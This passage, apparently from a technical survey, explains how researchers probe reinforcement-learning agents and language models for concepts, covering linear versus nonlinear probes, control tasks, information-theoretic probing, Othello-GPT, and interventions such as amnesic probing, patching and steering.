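A simulator can supply far more labels than researchers want to study. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes keeping a concept if removing it would make states that need different actions look the same.

Their method uses the action value Q(s, a), which is the discounted total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The distance between two states s and s′ is the largest difference that any action makes:

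D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The error ε of a set of concepts is the largest distance between any two states that have the same value for every concept in the set.

In their example, states 1 to 4 form a ring, and the agent can move left, move right or stay. Each step that begins in an odd-numbered state earns 1, and the others earn nothing. The agent may use only one of two concepts: "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3". If γ, the discount on later rewards, is 0.9, staying in an odd state forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting in an even state is worth 9, because the agent must first spend a step moving to an odd one.

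"Even" groups state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4. The states in each pair have identical action values, so ε is 0. The agent can move when the number is even and stay when it is odd, which earns an average of 9.5 over the four starting states. "Divisible by 3" groups states 1, 2 and 4 together. Staying for one step is worth 10 in state 1 but 8.1 in state 2, so ε is 1.9. The best single action for all three states is to keep moving in one direction until the agent reaches state 3. This earns an average of about 9.1, because an agent that starts in state 1 moves when it should stay.

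Raman and colleagues' algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection, estimates action values for states visited by a trained policy, then searches a list of candidate concepts for a small set that separates the states whose action values differ most. They prove that a policy limited to the chosen concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value relative to the best possible policy. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 20,000 times ε, so the guarantee means little unless ε is almost zero. Their proof that the algorithm finds the smallest possible ε also relies on a constraint that they dropped in the experiments because it worsened performance.

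The case for the method therefore rests on its results. The researchers let it select a quarter of the available concepts and supplied their exact values. Policies using the selected concepts beat the best of three simpler selection methods in four out of five tasks, by 5% in a boxing game to 159% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The method did poorly in *Pong*. In MiniGrid, a gridworld with a key and a door, it chose on average three of the four concepts for the direction the agent was facing, but only one of ten for the key's position and one of ten for the door's.

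Raman and colleagues designed the method for building policies, not for choosing probe labels. It could shorten a list of labels, but it might also remove the ones that matter most for a study of goals. In the 5-by-5 grid, "the goal is in the top-right corner" is true in every training state, so leaving it out makes no two of those states harder to tell apart, but it may describe what the agent is pursuing. The action values also come from the intended reward and a policy that is good at earning it, though not necessarily perfect (in MiniGrid, one trained for only 100,000 steps was enough). An agent that has learned a different goal may rely on concepts that the intended task doesn't need, and the method might remove those too.

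### Agents that act through named concepts

The labels described so far stay outside the agent. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* instead introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which can act only on named concepts. A program lists the objects in each frame with properties such as position and size. In the experiments, this information came from OCAtari, which can read it from the console's memory. Fixed functions then calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these values, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree so that anyone can follow the tests behind an action. In a skiing game, for example, the agent turned right because its signed horizontal distance to a flag was more than 15 pixels.

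The tree for *Pong* made the agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle easy to see, because its tests compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Ordinary deep agents have the same weakness, but heat maps of what influenced them had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed sensible. The researchers also easily corrected the SCoBots by removing the opponent from the list of concepts, and the resulting agents could play with the opponent's paddle visible or hidden.

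In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. The unguided agent stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys. The agent was doing what the reward encouraged, so this isn't goal misgeneralisation. The researchers used the named concepts to add a reward for progress towards the joey, and the new agents completed the level every time.

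The paper describes SCoBots as at least on a par with deep agents across nine games, but the version guided by people scored 69.0 in *Boxing*, compared with 90.3 for the deep agent. An unguided SCoBot scored 97.1, so the guided version's lower score seems to come from the choice of concepts rather than the bottleneck itself. The guided version lacked the boxers' previous positions, among other things, which may have made their movements hard to judge. It was slightly behind the deep agent in *Freeway* and ahead in the other seven games. However, the SCoBots received almost perfect information about objects, and in some games extra rewards, while the deep agents had to learn from images.

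How well an agent plays depends on the concepts that people supply. Removing the relation functions made the decision-tree agents worse in six of the nine games, but clearly affected the neural-network versions in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, while a decision tree has to approximate it with many separate tests. The mazes in *Ms. Pac-Man* are a harder case because a list of objects does not describe which routes are open. In CartPole, Raman and colleagues similarly found that agents with only two concepts never scored above 38 out of 100, while agents with three concepts, each predicted with 95% accuracy, reached 77.

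## Linear and nonlinear probes

The researcher has to decide how much computation the probe may do. A more flexible probe, such as iSEE's boosted trees, can find information that a linear probe misses, but it may compute something that the agent never computed.

### Formulas for three probes

Let h₁, h₂, …, h_d be the activations at one time step. For a numerical concept, such as the distance to a coin, the simplest choice is a linear regression probe:

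ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here ŷ is the predicted label. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that make the average squared error over N recorded steps as small as possible:

loss = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Researchers usually score the probe on held-out steps, which played no part in training, using R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of the held-out labels. A perfect probe has an R² of 1. One that does no better than always predicting the average has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R².

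For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic probe turns the same weighted sum, written w·h for short, into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Its training loss is the cross-entropy, with y = 1 for "yes" and y = 0 for "no":

loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

If the true answer is "yes", the loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. The held-out score is usually accuracy or F1. When a concept has more than two possible answers, the probe calculates one weighted sum for each, and the softmax function converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

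A one-hidden-layer probe is a small neural network. It calculates some intermediate values u₁, u₂, … and then applies a logistic probe to those:

uⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·h + cⱼ)

p = σ(v·u + b)

The step that replaces negative numbers with 0 lets the probe respond to combinations of activations. Without it, the two rounds of weighted sums would be equivalent to one, and the probe would be linear. The loss and the held-out score are the same as for the logistic probe.

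Linear and nonlinear probes can differ greatly in size. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) describes probes that take 4,096 activations from a language model. The linear version has 4,097 adjustable numbers, and a nonlinear version with 256 hidden units has 1,049,089.

### One square or the whole layer

Some networks keep the layout of the environment in their activations. In the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied, each of the three layers has an 8-by-8 grid of memory cells that matches the 8-by-8 board, with 32 numbers per square. A probe can therefore use the 32 numbers at one square to predict the concept for that square. With five possible labels (four directions and "never"), it needs 32 × 5 = 160 weights, which it reuses at every square. A probe using the surrounding 3-by-3 patch needs 1,440, and one using the whole layer needs 10,240.

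Small probes like these can show where the agent stores information. One pair of probes predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square. Averaging the paper's second-layer scores for the five answers gives a macro F1 of 0.93 for the single-square probe and 0.95 for the 3-by-3 probe. Including the neighboring squares adds almost nothing, so the agent seems to store the direction for each square at that square.

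A single-square probe will miss anything the network spreads across the layer or stores in an unexpected place. Whole-layer probes avoid that problem, but they can build a concept out of other concepts. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) probed a similar agent for the value of its situation (the reward still to come). Single-square probes scored between 41.0% and 79.2%, depending on the layer, and whole-layer probes did much better. The paper suggests that the whole-layer probes may have been indirectly counting the squares the agent was going to step on. Each step slightly reduces the reward, so that count almost fully determines the value.

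### A concept that a linear probe cannot find

Suppose two switches in a gridworld control a door. The door is open exactly when one switch is up and the other is down, a relation called exclusive-or, so flipping either switch opens a shut door and shuts an open one. Suppose also that the agent has one activation for each switch, h₁ and h₂, equal to 1 when the switch is up and 0 when it is down, and that all four combinations are equally common in the recordings.

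| h₁ | h₂ | Door open? | Logistic probe | u₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂) | u₂ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) | u₁ − 2u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The logistic probe ends up predicting 0.5 every time. Increasing the weight on h₁ helps when the second switch is down and hurts just as much when it is up, so training leaves both weights at zero, with a chance-level loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2).

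No other weights would get all four rows right. The weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b would have to be negative in both "no" rows and positive in both "yes" rows. But the sums in the two "no" rows add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the sums in the two "yes" rows, and the same total can't be both negative and positive. (A linear rule can get three rows right by predicting "open" unless both switches are down, but its loss is higher.)

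A network with two hidden units solves the problem. The last column is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut, and σ(10(u₁ − 2u₂) − 5) converts these values into probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007.

The agent could have the information even though the linear probe fails, because the two switches together determine whether the door is open. The network's success shows that the information is there, but not that the agent has ever worked out whether the door is open. The agent may store only the two switch positions, which the nonlinear probe then combines. If the agent also had a third activation that was 1 whenever the door was open, a linear probe would succeed. That would be better evidence that the agent tracks the door itself, provided the door wasn't in plain view.

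A linear probe can also compute a concept from other information that the agent encodes. In the empty 5-by-5 grid described earlier, the number of steps to the top-right corner is 10 minus the agent's column minus its row. A linear probe could therefore predict that distance perfectly from an agent that encoded only its own position and did not have reaching the corner as a goal.

When both linear and nonlinear probes fail, the information is more likely to be missing, although the cause may also be too little data or a poor choice of probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a one-hidden-layer probe to check cases where linear probes had done badly. The nonlinear probe found nothing extra and generally scored lower (0.525 against 0.560 in one case), so the restriction to linear probes could not explain the poor results.

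### Why researchers look for linear codes

Each layer of a typical network starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so any of its units can pick up a linearly encoded concept in a single step. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, suggest this as one reason networks form linear codes, though they leave a full explanation to later work. A linear probe's weights also give a direction along which a researcher can edit the activations. Because the probe computes so little itself, its success is easier to credit to the network. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, gives this as the usual reason for choosing simple probes.

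But an agent can use a concept without encoding it linearly. Its later layers can combine h₁ and h₂ the same way the small network did, so the agent could walk through the door at the right moments without any single activation or direction for "the door is open". A linear encoding also doesn't show that the agent uses the concept.

### Is the probe doing the work?

A powerful image classifier could learn to find the coin accurately in raw images from CoinRun. It might do just as well on the activations of an agent that merely passes the image along, so its accuracy would not show that the agent has a concept of coins. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything in the input.

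They responded by measuring how much a probe can learn on its own. They studied ELMo, a network that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and probed it for parts of speech, using 45 tags for categories such as singular noun. They then created a control task that randomly assigned one of the same 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. The control task involves no grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags.

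Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task, but by 21.6 points at memorising meaningless labels. Its high score on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 hidden units made it far more selective and left its accuracy on the real task almost unchanged. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by randomly switching off some of its units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

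But simple probes are not always the right choice. In predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0% and a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably choose a more complex one.

### Control tasks for agents

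An agent's recordings contain no words, so a control task must attach its random labels to something else that recurs, such as the squares of a fixed maze. The researcher could give every square a random "yes" or "no" and use it as the label whenever the agent stands there. If a probe for "the target is visible" learns these random labels almost as well as the real ones, it may be recognising squares and remembering which ones have a view of the target. The same squares must appear in the training and test data, because a probe can't predict random labels for squares it hasn't seen. For the same reason, testing on entirely new mazes already prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising places.

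Some labels also vary with the time elapsed in an episode, as when an agent gets steadily further from its starting point. *Refit the Probe* controls for this by swapping whole label sequences between recordings, which preserves their timing but breaks their connection with the activations. On one task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

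Another method compares only moments with the same timing. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) probed robot policies for how well an attempt was going. It paired moments from the same task and time step whose labels differed by at least 0.20, and counted how often the probe gave the higher score to the moment with the higher label. The probe could not use the task or the elapsed time to choose within a pair. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffled the real labels among states at the same position in a language model's chain of reasoning, and all 50 probes in its main analysis beat the shuffled versions.

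*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a measure of probes. Its own method learned the random word tags with 74.48% accuracy, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that success on a control task may partly reflect the network, not just the probe. Likewise, if a navigation agent encodes its position very precisely, even a linear probe will have low selectivity, because it will easily learn a random label for each square.

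### Untrained networks and raw observations

Other baselines keep the real labels and change the probe's input. One takes the input from an untrained network of the same design, which iSEE and the Atari study also used to see how much of a score was due to training.

Accuracy alone can understate what training did. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. Each word's identity was easy to recover from the untrained network, so the probe could rely heavily on it. Words were harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe must have relied more on something ELMo had learned.

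The other common baseline is a probe that receives the raw observation. For the Sokoban agent's box pushes, the single-square probe scored 0.93 on the agent's activations but only 0.25 on the observation, where the 3-by-3 probe scored 0.52. These gaps are large, but part of each may arise because the baseline probe has less information. It receives only a small patch of the observation, while the agent's activations at one square can contain information from all over the board, because the network passes information between neighbouring squares. A network trained on the whole board would be a stronger baseline.

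Limiting the size of the probe answers the objection more directly, since 160 weights can't do much planning. But there is no principled way to choose the limit, and a strict one brings back the risk of missing whatever the agent encodes nonlinearly. It is more informative to train probes of several sizes on the agent's activations, on an untrained network's activations and on the observations. If a small probe does well only on the trained agent, the agent probably computed most of the concept itself. If the scores on the three inputs converge as the probes grow, the larger probes are probably computing the concept.

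### The argument from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject the objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argue that a probe is meant to estimate how much information the activations carry about the label, so researchers should use the best-performing probe they can get.

Information theory measures uncertainty about a label T by its entropy, H(T), in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known, and the difference is the mutual information:

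I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy on new data is never smaller than H(T | R). Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit on the information the activations carry about T, and a better probe gives a tighter limit. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and the probe's cross-entropy on the activations of BERT, a language model, was 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about parts of speech, or 94% of H(T).

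On this view, a probe can learn the task only if the activations contain the information, so it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the concept or the probe merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues also see nothing wrong with memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language. They point out that a simple lookup table would be the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task.

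Processing data can't add information to it, so a network's activations R can't contain more information about a property T than the input S they are calculated from, or I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two inputs produce the same activations, the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information sentences contain about their grammar, which is a property of language and not of BERT.

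An agent without memory receives only the current image as input, so its activations can't contain more information about the coin than the image does. A powerful enough probe would do at least as well on the image itself. Finding the coin's position in the CoinRun agent's activations therefore shows at most that the network has kept this information.

An agent with memory calculates its activations from everything it has received since the episode began, so if a probe on the activations is more accurate than every probe on the current observation, that is good evidence that the agent remembers something. But the activations can't contain more information than the full history. This is true even of information about the agent's future actions, because a sufficiently large probe given the history could learn to imitate the whole policy and predict what it will do. When a small probe can predict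 those actions from the activations, the agent has put the information into a convenient form.

Real networks do lose information, which makes probing more useful than the theorem suggests. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) trained networks to compress observations in different ways, then tested which features survived. When the training took reward into account, the network kept the two features that mattered for the task, and probes predicted them perfectly. It dropped the two irrelevant features. Probes for those did no better than chance (about 51%), and the mutual information was zero. In a case like this, a probe's failure helps show what the training preserved.

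In practice, the estimates also depend heavily on the probe. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, which takes the surrounding sentence into account, with word vectors that ignore it. In theory BERT can't contain less information about parts of speech, yet the probes found more in BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, for example, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with the word vectors. The probes had failed to extract all the information from limited data. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that such comparisons are accurate only when the two probes miss similar amounts of information.

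Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous way to measure that. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to communicate the labels to somebody who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe itself. A probe that needs many parameters or examples therefore scores badly even if it ends up accurate.

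The two sides are largely measuring different things. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent has lost information about the coin should use the strongest probe available. A simple probe compared against good baselines is more informative about whether training has made that information easy for the rest of the policy to use, which is the more important question in a search for the agent's goal.

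### Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute about linear and nonlinear probes concerns Othello-GPT, which is a sequence model rather than a reinforcement learning agent. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as A4, and was neither told the rules nor rewarded for winning. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it proposed an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

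Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The retrained network still predicted legal moves in those games, with an error rate of 0.02%, so it was not just repeating games from its training data. To test whether the network represented the position on the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with one hidden layer did well.

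Nanda and colleagues then probed the same network with different labels. They classified each square according to whether its disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), or was empty. With these labels, linear probes were almost perfect. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong, from the best layer to the worst. (Nanda and colleagues report accuracies, converted here to errors.)

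| Network, probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, linear, black/white/empty | 20.4–23.1 | 25.0–37.8 |
| Trained, nonlinear, black/white/empty | 1.7–11.3 | 1.3–36.6 |
| Trained, linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 0.4–9.1 |
| Untrained, linear | 26.7–28.9 | 63.0–66.1 |
| Untrained, nonlinear | 25.4–26.4 | not tested |

The columns are not directly comparable, partly because the two papers number the layers differently. The results for untrained networks are particularly far apart. Nanda and colleagues' 63% error is worse than the 38.2% they report for always choosing each square's most likely state, so it is a poor guide to what an untrained network preserves. Li and colleagues' baseline is more useful. Their nonlinear probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network and under 2% wrong on the best layer of the trained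 one, so to reconstruct the board, it must have relied on what the network had learned.

The two sets of labels are related by the exclusive-or from the door example. An occupied square is black if the disc is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. Even if a network linearly encodes both "mine" and whose turn it is, a linear probe can't recover "black" from them. The probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, but would do no better than chance on the colours of the discs. About 47% of squares are occupied, so it would get about half of those, or 23.5% of all squares, wrong, which is close to the error rates both groups found in most layers.

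The objection to powerful probes was therefore partly right about Othello-GPT, since Li and colleagues' probe was apparently computing "black" from other facts. But the network does represent the board, and both groups supported this conclusion by editing the activations, which changed the moves the network predicted. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) obtained almost the same accuracies with the new labels, and its linear probes succeeded even on a single-layer version of the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to larger language models and also supports the claim that they learn the board.

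"Mine" and "yours" are natural labels in hindsight, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. In their hypothetical example, a network that calculates gravity has a unit equal to the square of a distance. A researcher could call this unit a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. They also found that linear probes could identify the discs flipped by the latest move, with F1 scores of up to 0.97, although they had not expected the network to encode this.

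When a linear probe fails on an agent, the researcher should try other labels before concluding that the agent lacks the concept or using a larger probe. A navigation agent, for example, may encode a target's position as "ahead and to the left" rather than as map coordinates. Trying many labels makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance, so the researcher should confirm the chosen label on recordings not used to choose it.

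## Testing whether the agent uses a concept

A probe can succeed on information that the policy never uses, for several reasons. The network may keep a detail of the image because nothing in training discouraged it. The detail may be correlated with something the policy does use, as the coin in CoinRun was with the end of the level. Or the information may lie in a part of the activations that the later layers don't use.

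In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared what a probe can decode from the language model BERT with what BERT uses. A linear probe detected whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet BERT still predicted words with about 94% accuracy after the researchers removed this information. Across six linguistic properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much BERT relied on the property, although six cases are too few to establish much.

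To find out whether a policy uses a concept, a researcher has to intervene by changing the network's activations while it runs, then check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

### Removing, patching and steering

Let h be the activations at one time step, and let v be a direction of length 1, such as a linear probe's weights divided by their length. Then v·h measures how far the activations extend in that direction. The table gives the three main interventions, with an invented example. In the example, h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so v·h = 3. The activations from another situation are h′ = (0, 10), so v·h′ = 8, and the steering strength α is 10.

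| Intervention | New activations | Example | Prediction if the policy uses the concept | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | h − (v·h)v | (3.2, −2.4) | Behaviour stops depending on the concept | Remove equally many random directions |
| Patching | h + (v·h′ − v·h)v | (8, 4) | The agent acts as if the concept had its value in the other situation | Patch along random directions |
| Steering | h + αv | (11, 8) | Actions that suit the concept become more likely as α grows, and less likely if α is negative | Add random vectors of the same length |

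Removal sets v·h to zero. Masking a unit, as iSEE does, is the special case in which v picks out a single unit. Zero may be an unusual value for v·h, so researchers often set it to its average instead.

Patching needs two situations that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. A researcher can also patch the whole of h by replacing it with h′. Steering needs only one situation, a direction and a strength α. Bush and colleagues used steering to change a Sokoban agent's plans. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the network may break down, so it makes sense to try a range of values.

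Suppose an agent at a fork remembers that its target is on the left, and the researcher patches in activity from an episode with the target on the right. The most sensitive measurement is the change in the action probabilities at that step. Researchers often summarise it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after the edit. D is zero if nothing changes and positive if anything does, even in the wrong direction, so the researcher should also report whether "turn right" became more likely. The route shows whether the effect lasts, since the probabilities may shift for one step and the agent may still go left.

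Return, the total reward in an episode, is as crude a measure as the success rate, since it would fall whether the edit redirected the agent or merely confused it. Return also measures performance on the intended goal, so if the agent has learned a different goal, removing a concept that guides it toward that goal might not lower the return.

As with masking, almost any edit does some damage, so the researcher needs random controls. There should be several, because a single random vector may happen to have an unusually large or small effect.

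### Amnesic probing and its controls

Elazar and colleagues called their removal method amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe did no better than always giving the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

The experiment had two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the correct labels back to the edited network and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers after this retraining, the missing concept can account for the drop in accuracy.

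*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and also tried gentler ways to remove a concept. One of these, mean projection, needs to remove only one direction per label, which is the average of the activations for that label minus the average for all the others. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the random control after the slash. Accuracy without any edit was 94.12%.

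| Property removed | Elazar and colleagues | Repeat, same method | Repeat, mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 7.05 / 12.31 | 8.74 / 4.67 | 79.49 / 93.98 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 12.31 / 56.47 | 14.6 / 4.86 | 65.39 / 93.85 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 61.92 / 89.65 | 72.95 / 90.21 | 86.87 / 94.05 |

The random control greatly weakens the first row's evidence that BERT depends on grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, and removing random directions instead did nearly as much harm. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.78%, so the method had destroyed other information too. In the repeat, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases.

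Mean projection removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions. Random removal on that scale hardly mattered, while removing the concept still lowered accuracy in all three cases. So BERT does seem to use these properties, but much less than the original figures suggest. For the 45 parts of speech, the loss shrank from 82 percentage points to 29. (The smaller figure could be too low, because mean projection may leave nonlinear traces of the concept.)

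In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose checking the edit itself before looking at behaviour. They train separate probes to measure completeness, C, which is how fully the edit changed the intended concept, and selectivity, S, which is how little it changed other concepts. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something else.) Both scores run from 0 to 1, and reliability is 2CS/(C + S). An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is 0.

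In tests on BERT, edits that changed a concept's value were more reliable in every layer than edits that removed the concept. If the same holds for agents, changing "the target is on the left" to "the target is on the right" is a better test than deleting the target's location. Changing the location also gives a more specific prediction.

### Decoy objects in a gridworld

Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, made that kind of change in a small model that navigates a gridworld. The model sees either a key or a ball beside its starting position, then walks down a corridor with a key on one side of the far end and a ball on the other. It should then go to the object that matches the first one, which is no longer in view.

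MemoryDT is a decision transformer, so it learned by imitating recorded episodes rather than by trial and error. It has three layers and predicts the next action from a sequence of observations, past actions and a number, the reward-to-go, that specifies how much reward the episode should bring. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* reports that the training data were 24,000 episodes from an agent trained with PPO. In two-thirds of them, the agent acted much more randomly than usual, so the recordings included mistakes and recoveries. MemoryDT usually walks to the matching object when the reward-to-go is high, and it walks to the other one when the reward-to-go is zero.

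The model has a learned list of 256 numbers for each object at each position in its field of view, and it represents an observation by adding up the lists for everything in view. Bloom and Bailey selected the lists for keys and balls at positions where the first object can appear. They used principal component analysis to find the direction in which those lists varied most, rather than training a probe on the observation representations. This direction separated keys from balls regardless of position, so they called it the instruction feature. The same method gave two directions for the objects at the end of the corridor, one for how they look from the start and one for how they look from the far end.

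If the model reads the instruction feature, extra objects that carry the opposite value should fool it. When the first object was a key, Bloom and Bailey added two balls to the first observation, at places where the model would see the first object from other points on its route. They then measured its preference between left and right at the end of the corridor, using the difference between the scores (logits) that the network calculates for the two actions before converting them into probabilities:

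effect = (difference with decoys − original difference) / (difference after a real swap − original difference)

An effect of 1 means that the decoys worked as well as replacing the key with a ball. The best result was 0.92, and most were between 0.80 and 0.90. A single decoy sometimes produced about half the effect of two, and sometimes almost no effect.

The two decoys also shifted the instruction feature less than a real swap did, which may explain why they had a smaller effect. When Bloom and Bailey edited the feature directly, without adding any objects, the preference between left and right changed much as it had with the decoys and the real swap. This suggests that the decoys worked by changing the feature. They also worked on a second model with a slightly different design trained on the same data.

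The edits did not always reverse the model's choice. Its preference stayed the same when the reward-to-go was high and the final objects were in one particular arrangement. Bloom and Bailey had expected MemoryDT to follow a simple rule that combined the first object with the final arrangement, and concluded that it only approximates this rule.

They compared their edits with the original observation and with a real swap, but didn't report any edits along random directions. A random edit would be unlikely to produce such a specific reversal, but putting irrelevant objects in the same places would have shown how much any unfamiliar scene shifts the choice. The feature is in the model's input representation, before its three layers, so the experiment shows that the model uses the feature but not how it uses it.

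The instruction feature helps determine where the model goes only in combination with other inputs, so it isn't a goal by itself either. The same "key" signal leads the model to the key or to the ball, depending on the reward-to-go.

### A decodable intention that barely affected behaviour

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) describes the opposite result. It is one researcher's blog report on a small experiment, so it is much weaker evidence than a replicated study. Two agents on a 9-by-7 grid each had to reach a goal through one of three corridors, and lost reward if they collided. Neither was told the other's goal. Both used the same recurrent network, trained with a multi-agent version of PPO.

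A linear probe predicted the partner's corridor from an agent's memory with a macro F1 of 0.344 at the start of an episode, about what guessing would give, and 0.903 by the fifth step. By then the memory clearly contained information about where the partner was going, but the probe may have been relying on the partner's position, since the partner may already have been close to its corridor. The report gives no score for a probe that received only the current observation, so it does not rule this out.

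Cao then steered the agent by scaling the probe's direction for a corridor to match the size of the agent's memory activations and adding it to the memory. The action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but the agent's longer-term behaviour did not change. The direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, with 1.35 times the KL divergence, but the directions for the left and centre corridors did not.

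Cao favors the explanation that the probe found the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor, while the policy uses the information from other directions, perhaps spread thinly over many of them. Alternatively, the agent might have used the partner's position in each new observation instead of the information in its memory. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Cao also warns that because both agents shared a network, the decoded intention may result from the sharing rather than from one agent inferring it by watching the other.

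A second attempt, in the cooking game *Overcooked*, shows why return is hard to interpret. Adding a direction for "dish" to one agent's memory lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao could not work out what the agent had done differently or why.

### Directions that predict and directions that act

A simple approximation shows how Cao's explanation could be right. Let Δ = h′ − h be the difference between the activations in two situations, and let g contain the rate at which an action's score rises as each activation increases. For small changes, patching along v changes the score by approximately:

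(v·Δ)(g·v)

The first factor is how much the activations differ along v, and the second is how strongly the action depends on v. Steering changes the score by about α(g·v). A probe is trained to find a direction along which the activations differ reliably between the concept's values, but its training does not use g.

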